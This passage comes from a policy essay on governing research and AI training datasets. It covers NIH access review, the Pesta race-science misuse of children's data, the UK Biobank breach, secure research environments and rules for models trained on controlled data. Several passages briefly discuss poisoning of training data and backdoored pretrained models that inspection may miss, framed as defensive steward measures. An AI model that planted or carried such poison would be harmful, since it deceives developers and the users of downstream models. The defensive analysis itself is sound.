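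A company settles disputes about values by deciding for itself. That is reasonable for its own model, which is judged against the developer's intentions, but it works badly for a shared dataset, as developers who inherited C4's list of banned words found. A single laboratory can publish its data and filters, as the Allen Institute for AI does, so that others can at least see its choices and change them.

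Volunteers can do a lot of checking that no company would pay for. Wikipedia, the best example, handles contested subjects by asking editors to describe the main published views in proportion to their support in reliable sources, and to argue out the wording in public. This takes constant work, and editions in smaller languages don't have enough editors to do it. Volunteer projects without such routines have a worse record, including LAION-5B, which was withdrawn.

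BigScience tried to combine volunteers with formal rules. From 2021 to 2022, more than 1,000 researchers from about 60 countries worked on an open multilingual model, using a French public supercomputer. One group designed a system for institutions in different countries to host their own data under a common stewardship body. Others chose and documented the sources. Fluent speakers set the filter thresholds for their own languages. This is a good way to handle disputes about quality, because an English speaker can hardly judge whether Vietnamese or Yoruba text is normal.

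The resulting dataset covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. About 62% of it came from sources the participants had chosen and the rest from a filtered web crawl. The project publicly released only part of the dataset. The process was slow and relied on a huge amount of unpaid work, so a steward that has to publish a new version every few months could not easily repeat it.

BigCode, which Hugging Face and ServiceNow started in 2022, had a narrower task. It collected computer code under permissive licences and gave programmers a tool to check whether their work was included and ask for its removal. Letting owners choose whether to withdraw their code avoided many arguments about values.

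BigCode also made good use of human review. Eighteen volunteers looked through samples of about 300 types of file, and the project dropped 36 of them as a result. It paid about 1,400 crowd workers to mark personal details in 12,000 files, then used those files to train a program that found such details in the rest. But asking code owners to opt out puts the burden on people who may never hear of the dataset. The project's restrictions on harmful uses also mostly disappeared from applications built on its StarCoder model.

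Other proposals would run datasets as commons, meaning resources that their users manage together under rules they help to make. These proposals draw on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems for generations. The successful communities usually had clear membership, a say in the rules for the people affected by them, regular monitoring, penalties that rose with repeated offences, and a cheap way to settle disputes.

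A shared dataset is only partly like a fishery. Fishermen ruin a fishery by taking too much, but reading a dataset does not use it up, and the damage comes from what people add. Most people who write web pages have also never joined the community of dataset users, so that community cannot fine an anonymous commenter.

It could apply penalties to websites instead. If someone had planted comments on a site, it might first exclude the site's comments from the dataset, then exclude all its new pages, and finally remove the site from the source list, with a right of appeal at each step. Paid staff would have to run this, because an attack can succeed in hours and volunteers may take weeks to agree. The staff would also need to keep some detection methods private, which is hard to reconcile with governing the dataset openly.

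Few large training datasets have been run as commons for long, so the case for this approach rests mainly on Wikipedia and on resources quite unlike data. It is most promising for contested values, where speed matters less and no expert can give the right answer. However, a government or company could send supporters to join and outvote everyone else. Members could limit the damage by requiring a published reason for each decision and by labelling disputed material instead of deleting it.

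## Reviewing who may use the data

After deciding what goes into a dataset, its steward can also decide who may have a copy. Biobanks have far more practice at this than AI developers. NIH alone received about 47,200 requests for restricted genomic data in fiscal year 2023, nearly 190 per working day, and approved around 78% of them. These figures are from *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress.

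### From application to deletion

Suppose a professor of sleep medicine wants genetic records from dbGaP. Under NIH's guidebook for its repositories and the agreement that NIH has users sign, the request goes like this:

1. The professor applies from a university email address. Only permanent staff at about professor level may apply, so students and postdoctoral researchers cannot, and the repository must reject anyone who writes from a Gmail account.
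2. A signing official, who has the authority to bind the university legally, vouches for the professor. Collaborators at other universities normally file matching requests of their own.
3. The professor describes the project in a paragraph or two, covering its aims, design and planned analysis.
4. A data access committee of federal employees compares the description with what the people in the study consented to. If they agreed only to cancer research, the committee should refuse. It also considers whether the work could harm a group of people, for example by encouraging discrimination.
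5. The professor and the university promise to use the data only for this project, to keep it secure, not to identify anyone and not to pass it on. NIH posts the professor's name and a summary of the project online.
6. Approval lasts for up to 12 months. To renew it, the professor has to report any publications and violations. When the project ends, the university must destroy the data, except for an encrypted minimum that it may need to back up published results.

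If the professor or the university discovers a breach, they must tell NIH within 24 hours and send a written report within three working days. NIH can investigate, and it can suspend or end access.

UK Biobank, which had a breach of its own in 2026, uses a broader test of purpose. Its volunteers consented to health research in general, so its staff don't have to match each project to a different consent form. Applicants must show that they are bona fide researchers and that their project is health research in the public interest. The applicant's institution then pays a fee and signs a contract that limits the data to the approved project. If a researcher breaks the contract, UK Biobank can cut off access and demand that the institution delete the data.

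Both systems mostly compare one document with another. The reviewers read the applicant's own account of the project, and nobody visits the laboratory afterwards to check what the researchers are doing. Comparing documents is a sensible way to catch an honest researcher who has misread the consent terms, but it is much weaker against someone who lies.

### How race researchers got children's brain data

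The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has spent about a decade collecting brain scans, test results and DNA from more than 11,000 American children. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026), an article in The New York Times, describes how a small group obtained this data, along with records from an older study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. The group used the two datasets in at least 16 papers that claimed to find biological reasons for differences in intelligence between races. Mainstream geneticists reject the work as biased and unscientific.

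Most of the group could not have qualified for access, but Bryan Pesta could because he was a tenured professor of management at Cleveland State University. In March 2018 John Fuerst, a graduate student, suggested in an email that Pesta apply to study differences between men and women. Fuerst called this "a sneaky way" to get data for research on race, which the group did not expect NIH to approve. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish blogger, advised Pesta to disguise other proposals with medical terms.

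*Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (White, 2025), an appeals court opinion, describes what Pesta told NIH to get the Philadelphia data. In April 2018 he proposed to compare the cognitive ability of the sexes. In July he asked to study ancestry and mental illness. In September he proposed to test how well genetic scores for schizophrenia and educational attainment work across ethnic groups. The last request did mention intelligence and separate analyses of White and African American participants, so a suspicious reviewer might have guessed what the group was planning.

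Pesta and Fuerst analysed the data on a computer in Pesta's home. Without NIH's permission, Pesta also uploaded genetic data to a server in the Netherlands to predict the children's skin colour. In August 2019 they published a paper with Kirkegaard and another writer, Jordan Lasker, in a journal that Pesta edited. It claimed that European ancestry was associated with higher intelligence and that genes were probably part of the reason. But the only data on the children's social background was their parents' education, with nothing on income, so the paper could not separate the effects of genes from those of circumstances. The day before publication, Pesta had renewed one of his NIH requests without mentioning the paper.

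Other scientists complained, and in September NIH ordered Pesta to stop using the Philadelphia data while it investigated. About a year later, with the investigation still open, NIH approved Pesta's request for the ABCD data. When The Times asked why, NIH did not answer.

In May 2021 NIH found that Pesta had done research that his approved request didn't cover, sent data to an unapproved service and failed to report the paper. It banned him from its repositories for three years, its harshest penalty until then. Pesta appealed and lost. NIH added that Fuerst apparently had the Philadelphia data and was refusing to destroy it. The university dismissed Pesta in 2022. He sued, arguing that it had punished him for his views, but the courts found that it had dismissed him for misconduct. Pesta denies misleading NIH and says the research was meant to improve Black people's lives.

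None of NIH's three findings depended on whether the research was racist, which probably made the penalty easier to defend in court. A steward that wants to prevent harmful uses should therefore write rules about conduct, such as who may hold the data and what users must report, as well as rules about acceptable research topics.

The ban did not get the data back. Pesta told investigators that he had destroyed his copy but could not say for certain whether Fuerst had made another. Fuerst and his colleagues kept citing ABCD data, and a book they published in 2024 mentions the study about 200 times. Their co-authors have included a professor at a Russian state university and a freelance researcher in China, neither of whom could have obtained the data from NIH.

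McIntire also found that ChatGPT and Grok cited some of the group's papers when people asked about race and intelligence. Grok referred users of X to the research more than two dozen times in January 2026 alone. The chatbots probably found the papers by searching, as they did with most of the Pravda articles. Crawlers can still collect papers from the open web, so one person's misuse of a restricted dataset can later add value-distorting content to a public one. Search is the more immediate problem, because sixteen papers contain far less text than the hundreds of millions of tokens researchers have used to shift a model's values.

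### What changed afterwards

The study's leaders did not tell the families. After the article appeared, they explained in the ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* that they had wanted to avoid causing distress or drawing attention to the papers, and stressed that nobody had released names or addresses. Several families told The Times that they would never have joined the study had they known about this use. The families have the better argument, because the leaders' silence kept them from deciding whether to continue.

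According to the letter, NIH revoked Pesta's access after it discovered the ABCD misuse. The Times, however, reports that NIH banned him over the Philadelphia data before he had published anything from ABCD.

NIH has since moved the ABCD data to a new platform with stricter rules. Applicants must belong to an accredited institution, take training in responsible use, pass a test and have no record of data misuse or scientific misconduct. They must also keep the data on highly secure computers. Pesta was a professor at a real university and could have passed a test on the rules. The rule against past misconduct comes closest to addressing his case, but NIH had not yet reached a finding against him when it approved the ABCD request. Freezing new requests from anyone under investigation would have stopped him, though it would be somewhat unfair to people whom NIH later clears.

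Kirkegaard's circle was also interested in British data. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that a race-science group said it had accessed sensitive UK health data. According to McIntire's summary of that report, the British authorities had blocked Kirkegaard and his European colleagues because they were "not bona fide researchers". The refusal suggests the check on applicants worked. If the group's claim is true, it may have got the data from someone who passed that check, as Fuerst did from Pesta. But the group's claim alone is weak evidence that it had the data.

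### Counting the violations

McIntire reports 63 incidents since 2007 in which researchers improperly received NIH genomic data, used it for unapproved purposes or left it vulnerable to theft. GAO counts 40 violations between July 2018 and May 2024:

| Type of violation | Number |
|---|---|
| Publication did not cite the NIH database | 10 |
| Research outside the approved request | 7 |
| Security breach, such as a compromised server | 7 |
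| Research that broke limits on reuse of the data | 3 |
| Access by unapproved users | 3 |
| Failure to remove identifying details | 3 |
| Other | 7 |

The two totals cover different periods and probably different offences. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) lists another 38 cases from 2007 to July 2018. Five of them involved researchers who presented or tried to publish results before the end of a waiting period that protects the scientists who collected the data. The Times does not explain its method, but leaving out these five cases and GAO's ten missing citations gives exactly its figure:

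(38 − 5) + (40 − 10) = 63

NIH told The Times that it had approved more than 92,000 requests since 2007, which would mean about one known incident for every 1,500 approvals. (GAO's figure for 2023 alone is so large that the two figures must be based on different ways of counting requests.) This rate includes only the problems NIH learned of, and GAO found that NIH relied on researchers' progress reports, people who reported themselves and whistleblowers. NIH did not routinely check whether users had encrypted the data or secured their servers, and its officials said that comprehensive reviews would be difficult because there was so much research to oversee.

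Pesta came to NIH's attention because other scientists read his paper. Someone who never published would have been much harder to catch, and Kirkegaard had pointed out in an email that data could be useful for private analyses. In 2024 a researcher in China obtained the ABCD data by falsely claiming a position at an American university, according to a former NIH official and one of the study's directors. NIH officials told GAO that none of the 40 violations involved China or the other "countries of concern", so either this incident was discovered after May 2024 or it was missing from the list.

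About a dozen of the 38 cases on the older list were also errors by NIH or its committees. In one, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval, and the applicant downloaded the data. When researchers went beyond their approved projects, NIH usually suspended them for three or six months. By September 2024, eight of the 40 later violations had led to penalties, and NIH was still investigating nine.

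GAO recommended that NIH monitor users proactively. NIH (2025) responded with new standards for its repositories, which took full effect in February 2026. Repositories must now log downloads and verify applicants' identities more thoroughly, which should make it harder to fake a university post. GAO has marked its recommendation as implemented. But a download log can't record what happens to a copy on someone's home computer, so it would not have revealed what Pesta and Fuerst were doing.

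### What the rules cost honest researchers

Since January 2025, NIH's most expensive new rule has required users of controlled genomic data to attest that their institution meets NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information. COGR, an association of research universities, asked for more time. NIH refused but allowed institutions to deviate from some requirements, according to COGR's *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025). NIH also lets users outside the US attest to an equivalent international standard.

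*Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025), from Wake Forest CTSI, a medical research institute in North Carolina, announced a pause in access to dbGaP and similar repositories that October. More than 25 internal teams were working on the standard's 110 controls with help from outside contractors, and the institute expected to finish by early 2026.

Andrew Lynn, a neuroscientist at the University of Louisville, wanted only brain scans and questionnaires from the ABCD Study. But the new NIH security rules covered all of the study's data because some of it was genetic, and the university had no compliant servers. Lynn's group lost access for two months before finding a limited, temporary workaround (Michelman, 2026, *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, Science). A steward could avoid much of this disruption by storing the sensitive parts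 of a dataset separately and applying the strictest rules only to them.

The standard addresses a real problem, since seven of the violations on GAO's list were security breaches. But because NIH relies on attestation, the rule burdens honest users much more than dishonest ones. Pesta had told his university that he would analyse the data on its laptop but used his own computer, and the new standard would only have required another promise from him.

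Since April 2025, NIH has also barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled data. Researchers in these countries made about 7% of access requests in 2023, nearly all from China, and the committees had approved their requests at about the same rate as everyone else's. NIH imposed the ban partly because reviewing these requests took too much work. But the ban shuts out honest scientists, and the researcher who faked an American post got around an earlier restriction.

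Applicants have little recourse if NIH turns them down. The agreement lets NIH refuse a request "for any reason at NIH's discretion" and provides no appeal. NIH did hear Pesta's appeal against his ban, but it was reviewing its own decision.

An independent appeal would matter most where the rules are vague, and NIH's idea of harmful research is both vague and open to political change. Early in 2025 it removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from the description of stigmatising research in its guidelines for one large genetic database. In 2024 Adam Candeub, now the top lawyer at the US communications regulator, had compared discouraging such research to the persecution of Galileo. A committee should not block a question because it fears the answer, but people who give their DNA to a study are entitled to set conditions on its use. Researchers who dislike those conditions can look for other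 volunteers.

NIH may soon apply these controls to more data. In a draft policy from December, NIH (2025) proposed controlled access for many kinds of human data from the research it supports, including health records, genetic data and images of the face or head. Researchers could still share such data openly if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low. The public comment period closed on 18 March 2026. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), a page that tracks rule changes, still listed the policy as under consideration.

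### Gates on AI datasets

On Hugging Face, the owner of a dataset can require users to log in, share their contact details and accept the owner's terms before downloading it. Some owners approve all requests automatically, while others review each one. Under NIH's draft policy, a repository that only registers its users would not count as controlled access. This distinction is fair, since a user can accept any terms and then ignore them.

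Registration does give the steward a list of people to contact when something goes wrong. An institution discovered that a dataset it had submitted to NIH included someone who had withdrawn from the study. NIH asked the 49 approved users who had downloaded the data to destroy their copies, and confirmed that they had. It did the same with 64 users in another case, where 77 people had not consented to broad sharing. A steward who found poisoned documents in a training dataset could use such a list to warn developers, who otherwise might never hear about them. BigCode already asks people who download its code collection to agree to replace old versions after it removes files. These promises are hard to enforce, as Fuerst's refusal shows, and deleting a file does not change a model that has already trained on it.

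Most developers would want to know if their data was poisoned, so a warning list doesn't require anyone to catch liars or judge a developer's purpose. For a large public dataset, registration may therefore provide most of the benefit of controlled access with far less work.

Gating a dataset after people have freely downloaded it does much less to prevent misuse, because they can share their copies, as users did with the autism photographs after Kaggle removed them. The gate then mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. The steward can still gate new versions, which would be useful for material that exists nowhere else, such as brain scans or the labels that mark dangerous text. Gating would do little for the cycling club's page, because anyone can copy it again from the club's website.

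Reviewing each developer's purpose would be harder still. An NIH committee can compare a proposal with the participants' consent, but the people who wrote most web pages never stated what research they would accept, and at best chose a licence. "Training a general-purpose language model" is an honest description of thousands of projects, including some that people later use for fraud. A fraudster could easily hide behind that description, as Pesta hid a study of race behind a few sentences about sex differences.

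NIH's rules on who may apply would exclude many people who now work on open AI, including students, independent programmers, and volunteer groups without a signing official. Large companies would easily meet the requirements. Those excluded would include some of the outsiders most likely to check a dataset for poisoning.

Reviewing who may use the data does not stop poisoning, because someone who plants comments on the cycling club's page never applies for the data. Some of NIH's methods would be more useful if stewards applied them to contributors. An institution that submits data to NIH must name a responsible investigator and certify that the data is suitable for sharing. This gives the steward someone to question and a way to find everything else the same contributor has supplied. The certification mainly concerns consent and privacy. It would not expose a determined liar, and it doesn't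 prevent honest mistakes, such as the faulty submissions that led to seven of the 38 incidents on the 2018 list.

Vetting contributors would suit collections of fine-tuning examples, where an attacker can upload a whole dataset at once and, as Draganov and colleagues found, reading the examples may not reveal the poison. A steward could verify each uploader's identity and hold back new uploaders' contributions until it had tested a model trained on them. This would exclude volunteers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, so the steward might accept their work into a separate collection with a clear warning. Vetting would suit a web crawl less well, because the steward would have to verify millions of strangers who don't know they are contributing.

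## Keeping controlled data inside a secure environment

NIH could ban Pesta from its repositories, but it could not get the children's data back, because it had let him download a copy. A trusted research environment avoids this problem by keeping the data on a secure platform and having researchers run their programs there. UK Biobank already had such a platform in April 2026, when its volunteers' health data appeared for sale on a Chinese website, but it did not yet inspect the files that researchers took out.

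### How the environment works

Suppose the professor of sleep medicine wants to know whether night shifts raise the risk of heart disease. In a well-run environment, the work goes like this:

1. The professor logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, and sees only the data approved for this project.
2. The professor writes a program on the platform, or asks to bring one in, and the platform runs it on the records. The program has no open connection to the internet, so it cannot send the records elsewhere.
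3. The platform logs who opened which files and when.
4. To take a table of results home, the professor submits it to an "airlock", where the steward's staff inspect it. This is output checking. According to Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, reviewers at that British biobank check that the results fit the aims of the study and that the file contains findings, not the data itself.

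Output checking takes some judgement, because a table of totals can still reveal something about one person. Suppose the professor's table lists 212 heart patients in a small town, of whom 209 work days and 3 work nights. A reviewer might hide the 3, but anyone could recover it by subtracting 209 from 212. UK Biobank therefore tells researchers to hide or round very small counts and to leave the hidden ones out of the totals.

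The government committed to making secure data environments the normal way to use NHS data for research in England (*Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data*, 2022). UK Biobank, an independent charity, made the change later.

### From downloads to a platform

In June 2026 UK Biobank (2026) published a report by its Oversight Committee, which the board had set up after the breach. The report traces the problem to 2012, when UK Biobank first opened to researchers. Sending out copies was then the standard way to share research data. Researchers' institutions signed a contract promising to keep the data secure, not to pass it on, and to delete it when the project ended, normally after three years.

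UK Biobank began building its platform in 2020 and opened it to all researchers in September 2021. It built the platform mainly because the whole genomes of 500,000 people were too large to send out. Researchers have never been able to download those genomes, but for almost three years after the platform opened they could still download nearly everything else. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies of data.

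UK Biobank then made the platform the default. By the end of August 2024 it had marked all the files it supplied as non-downloadable. Researchers still needed to download their results, though, and the platform treated any file they created as a result. Someone could open a protected file, change it slightly, save it as a new file and download that. Nothing on the platform prevented this, although the contract and a compulsory training course forbade it.

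UK Biobank already knew about the gap when the breach happened. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep GP records off the platform until it could check outputs, and it was choosing a supplier for an automated checking system. In effect, it treated the gap as too dangerous for GP records but tolerable for hospital diagnoses, which is hard to justify.

### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

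On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one of these advertised data on all 500,000 participants.

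UK Biobank gives each project its own coded participant numbers, so its staff could trace the data to particular projects, in two cases from screenshots alone.

| Where the trail led | How the data got out | What UK Biobank did |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login and exported the data, according to the lead researcher. | Banned the hospital and required the project to delete its data |
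| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and its partner, China-Japan Union Hospital | Unexplained. A screenshot in the listing showed their project's participant numbers, but the dataset that the Beijing hospital got from the seller matched a different project, based in Shanghai. | Banned both hospitals, but may reconsider when the investigation ends |
| Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered on the project used a registered researcher's account and exported the data, according to the lead researcher. | Banned the hospital and began closing its projects |

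If the first and third explanations are true, UK Biobank's vetting made no difference, because the people who took the data had never applied for it. A login does not show who is using the account. Requiring a code as a second proof of identity would not help much if the account's owner shared the code, and it is unclear whether the owners in these cases lent their logins willingly.

The platform then let the altered files out. Its operator checks for unusual downloads only after they happen. UK Biobank also pays a company to search the internet for leaked data. Neither the operator nor the company noticed the listings, and the committee's outside risk expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about the sales without the tip.

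Much of this account comes from the hospitals, which had an interest in blaming people outside the approved project. UK Biobank could not verify it independently and does not know who the sellers were or who stood to benefit. It has begun reviewing the platform's logs back to mid-2024, but they may be incomplete. According to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), Ian Murray, the minister who announced the breach, told the House of Commons that UK Biobank could not be entirely sure about the data involved.

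UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, said that Alibaba had removed the listings "before any sales were made", as quoted in Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026). The committee writes only that it believes there were no sales. This is difficult to establish because Xianyu's sellers deliver data through other services, such as online storage. The sellers could evidently deliver data, since a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained participants' records linked to the third listing, and the Beijing hospital got a dataset from the seller in the second listing.

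After the news broke, another anonymous researcher accused MUMDATA, a Chinese training company, of using the data without permission. UK Biobank could not link the sample it received to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University. It told the university to have the data removed.

### Records left on GitHub

Researchers had also been publishing participants' records by accident. Scientific journals often ask them to post the code behind their findings, usually on GitHub, and some researchers uploaded the data along with the code. UK Biobank first found such a case in 2022. It has since issued at least 80 legal takedown notices, according to Rocher and Morley in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and their dates for more than 400,000 people.

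In March 2026 The Guardian tested whether such a file could expose a named person. A volunteer told a reporter her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, and the reporter used them to find her hospital records (Digital Health, *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, 2026). UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so on average more than a thousand participants share a month and year of birth. The operation made her identifiable because very few of them will have had the same one at the same time.

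Collins (2026) replied in a letter to participants that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had chosen to share the information. Collins added that in 14 years UK Biobank had seen no evidence that anyone had been identified against their will. But a relative, colleague or employer may already know the same two facts, and someone who looked up a colleague's records would have no reason to report it. Rocher and Morley also point out that under the UK regulator's guidance, data counts as personal if someone could identify people in it through ordinary investigation and public sources, so removing names does not settle whether data is personal.

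The letter also assured participants that there had been no data breach and that UK Biobank would have told them about one. The listings appeared a month later, and many participants learned of them from the news. According to Murray's statement in Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026), the listed data could have included month and year of birth, one of the two facts the reporter had used.

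UK Biobank had already responded to the GitHub cases with compulsory training, a mandatory tool for checking code before publication, and daily automated searches of code repositories. These measures are useful, but keeping the records on the platform is a better remedy because a researcher without a local copy cannot upload one by mistake.

### Nine recommendations and a slow reopening

The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. They fall into three groups:

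- **Reporting and risk.** The board should hear about serious incidents within 24 hours. (In April it took a week.) UK Biobank should be able to contact every participant on the same day, and the board should review how much risk it will accept.
- **Security and access.** Outside experts should review UK Biobank's systems. UK Biobank should re-examine its whole approval process, consider tougher penalties, and set up a security team that looks for misuse.
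- **The data itself.** Researchers should delete old copies, and UK Biobank should audit some of them to make sure. An airlock should check everything that leaves the platform and, as soon as possible, control what enters it. UK Biobank should also commission research, with other health data projects, into how easily someone could identify participants.

The committee was not fully independent. Its chair also runs UK Biobank's committees on risk and information governance, and its secretary was the general counsel, who had helped manage the incident. But it hired an outside risk expert, whom the report does not name, and its findings about slow reporting and poor communication are fairly frank.

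An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considers the end of downloads the most important change, because the old arrangement was "built on trust". The old arrangement did rely on trust, but UK Biobank had officially ended most downloads two years before the breach, and it still had no airlock when the breach occurred.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, cutting off analyses that were still running. It told 28,582 researchers to expect access again in early May. It first planned to limit the size of exported files and monitor them daily. A size limit would have been weak protection, since a table with one diagnosis code for each of 500,000 people takes up only about 6.5 megabytes. UK Biobank then decided to keep the platform closed until it had better controls.

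In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced that access would return in phases from September. At first, researchers would be unable to download anything, even results. Later in the year, staff would check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. An annex to the committee's report gives a later date for that system, between April and June. Institutions would get access only after completing their training and annual reports and confirming that they had deleted data from finished projects.

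In mid-September researchers were still waiting. On 22 October Collins wrote that an independent security firm had approved the platform, but that UK Biobank still needed permission from the government and the national bodies that supply health records, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, refers to a "staged reopening" but does not mention anyone regaining access. UK Biobank hoped to accept new applications again in late 2026, and in July it postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027.

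The closure therefore lasted at least six months, and researchers reported missed thesis deadlines and funding at risk. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months. Introducing a manual airlock in 2024 would have been expensive, but it would probably have harmed researchers less than the closure did.

### Watching users after approval

UK Biobank had some oversight of approved researchers before the breach. Each institution filed an annual report listing the people with access and confirming that it was following the contract. Staff also compared publications with the approved project and looked for authors who were not registered on it. The committee's report calls the annual declarations "a real-time mechanism" for oversight, but institutions report on themselves and do so only once a year. They also can't report misuse they don't know about, such as a hospital student using someone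 else's login.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the breach to argue that stewards rely too much on trust and on review before access. The initial review should be followed by oversight that is proportionate to the risk and continues for as long as anyone uses the data. Inoue also argues that logs and secure platforms need to be tied to institutional accountability for what users do with the data.

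The breach supports this argument well, since every known failure happened after approval. A steward could, for example, check a login from an unfamiliar computer, hold any unusually large export until someone has reviewed it, and visit a few institutions without warning. The main objection is that constant monitoring costs money and treats thousands of honest researchers as suspects. A reasonable compromise is to watch logins and exports closely without monitoring the analyses themselves.

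Penalties after a breach are harder to get right, because banning a hospital gives managers a strong reason to supervise staff but also punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong. In the second case, UK Biobank banned two hospitals before anyone could explain how the data had leaked. Such bans may also discourage people from reporting problems at their own institution. Both tips in April came from researchers who wanted to stay anonymous, and the first revealed what UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed. A steward should therefore offer a safe way to report misuse, and treat institutions that report their own breaches more leniently.

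The UK government has put more emphasis on where users are. Under guidance published in July, it expects major holders of human genomic data to use secure environments and control access from abroad, according to HRA's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). All the institutions in this case were Chinese, and foreign institutions are harder to investigate, but the platform would have let users in the UK export the same files.

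### Using secure environments for training data

A secure environment can control later additions to a dataset if the steward checks imports as well as exports, but it does nothing about poisoned data already there.

In *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, UK Biobank promises controls on uploads from untrusted sources. *Secure Data Environments*, a set of notes on the NHS guidelines, also includes a rule that someone must assess and approve whatever enters. For a biobank, the obvious dangers are malicious software and outside records that would help a user identify participants. A steward of training data would also have to worry about poisoned examples and pretrained models that already contain a backdoor. Inspecting these on upload may not reveal the problem, as *Phantom Transfer* showed, but the platform can record who uploaded each file and keep it out of other users' workspaces until someone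 has tested it.

Outside researchers can add data even to biobanks. UK Biobank requires researchers to return their results so that others can use them. If someone returned a false measure of heart disease risk, the error could spread to later studies and to any model trained on the data. The sensible precaution is to store returned results separately from the original measurements and label each result with the project that produced it.

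The old copies are a more serious problem. About 1,500 institutions downloaded UK Biobank's data before the change in 2024, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it after their contracts ended. Some of the confirmations may be wrong. Around 200 institutions also have exemptions that let them keep downloaded data, typically until the end of 2026. UK Biobank at least knows whom to ask, unlike the steward of an open dataset. Material that never left the platform seems to have been safer. None of the listings is known to have included whole genomes, although the size of the genome files would also have deterred a thief.

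UK Biobank estimates that checking all outputs manually would take more than 80 full-time staff, or about one for every 360 researchers it emailed in April. It therefore wants an automated system that uses AI to sort files and passes only the doubtful ones to people. Either kind of check would make it much harder to take half a million records, but someone could still photograph the screen or disguise records as an ordinary set of results. The committee is therefore too confident in expecting that such an incident "should no longer be possible" once either check is in place.

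Most of UK Biobank's users take out tables and charts, which a trained person can read. An AI developer would want to take out a trained model, and nobody can tell by looking at its weights whether it has memorised someone's records.

It is also doubtful whether these platforms could support large training runs. UK Biobank reports in *Our latest data release, 2025 Scientific Conference, and new virtual user group* that its platform can run MONAI, a set of AI tools for medical images. But when UK Biobank ended most downloads, it judged the platform unsuitable for some image analysis and other very large computations. Imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank created the exemptions partly for them, so the most demanding users kept their own copies.

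Training a large language model would be far more demanding. To host this training on its own platform, a steward would have to give each developer in turn the use of a huge cluster of specialised chips for weeks, and developers would have to trust the steward with their unreleased code and models. They would also need the platform to stay open, which UK Biobank's users could not count on. The steward could instead install its controls in a developer's own data centre, but the developer's engineers would then be running the system meant to restrain them.

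Like gated downloads, a secure environment makes little sense for public web text but more sense for a small collection that exists nowhere else. Developers could fine-tune an existing model on such a collection with modest computing power, and the steward would have few enough users to check what each one brings in and takes out.

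## Models trained on controlled data

If the professor of sleep medicine trained a model on patients' records inside a secure environment, the model might be the most useful result to take out. But the output checks that work for tables would not reveal whether the model's weights contain fragments of those records.

Someone who knew the start of a patient's record could give it to the model and see whether it produced the rest, as Llama did with the RT article. Removing names does not prevent this. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint by a British campaign group for medical privacy, gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. The dates of the births are almost certainly unique to her, even in a whole country's records.

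Even if a model has memorised no individual's records, people the steward never approved can use it to benefit from the data. An insurer that could not get access to the records could use the model to estimate which of its customers will have a heart attack. Testing the weights for memorised records would not prevent this.

### NIH's temporary rule

NIH's answer, in March 2025, was to treat the weights as data. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), generative models that approved users train on controlled genomic data count as "Data Derivatives", and so do the models' parameters. The agreement that forbids users to pass on the data therefore covers the models too. In practice:

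- Researchers may not enter controlled data into public AI tools, because doing so hands the data to someone NIH has not approved.
- They may train a generative model on the data if NIH has approved that use.
- They may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users.
- They may not keep the model after the project closes, but they can apply to renew the project and go on using it.

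Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the limits on sharing and keeping models as a temporary pause. NIH asked how likely models are to leak genomic data and which techniques would reduce the risk. It took comments until 16 July and promised guidance. In August 2026 the March notice still listed no replacement, so the pause appears to have lasted at least 16 months.

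The rule's advantage is that nobody needs to measure what a model has memorised. However, a hospital cannot use the model, and another laboratory needs its own approval to check it. NIH lets users keep an encrypted minimum of data to back up published results, but the notice mentions no such exception for models, so a team would have to keep renewing a finished project or delete the model behind its own paper.

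The rule also depends on the same promises that failed with Pesta and Fuerst. The notice does not specify how the rule applies to synthetic records. A user could generate a million artificial patient records with the model and share them, and some might closely resemble those of real patients.

### Patient records in AI tools

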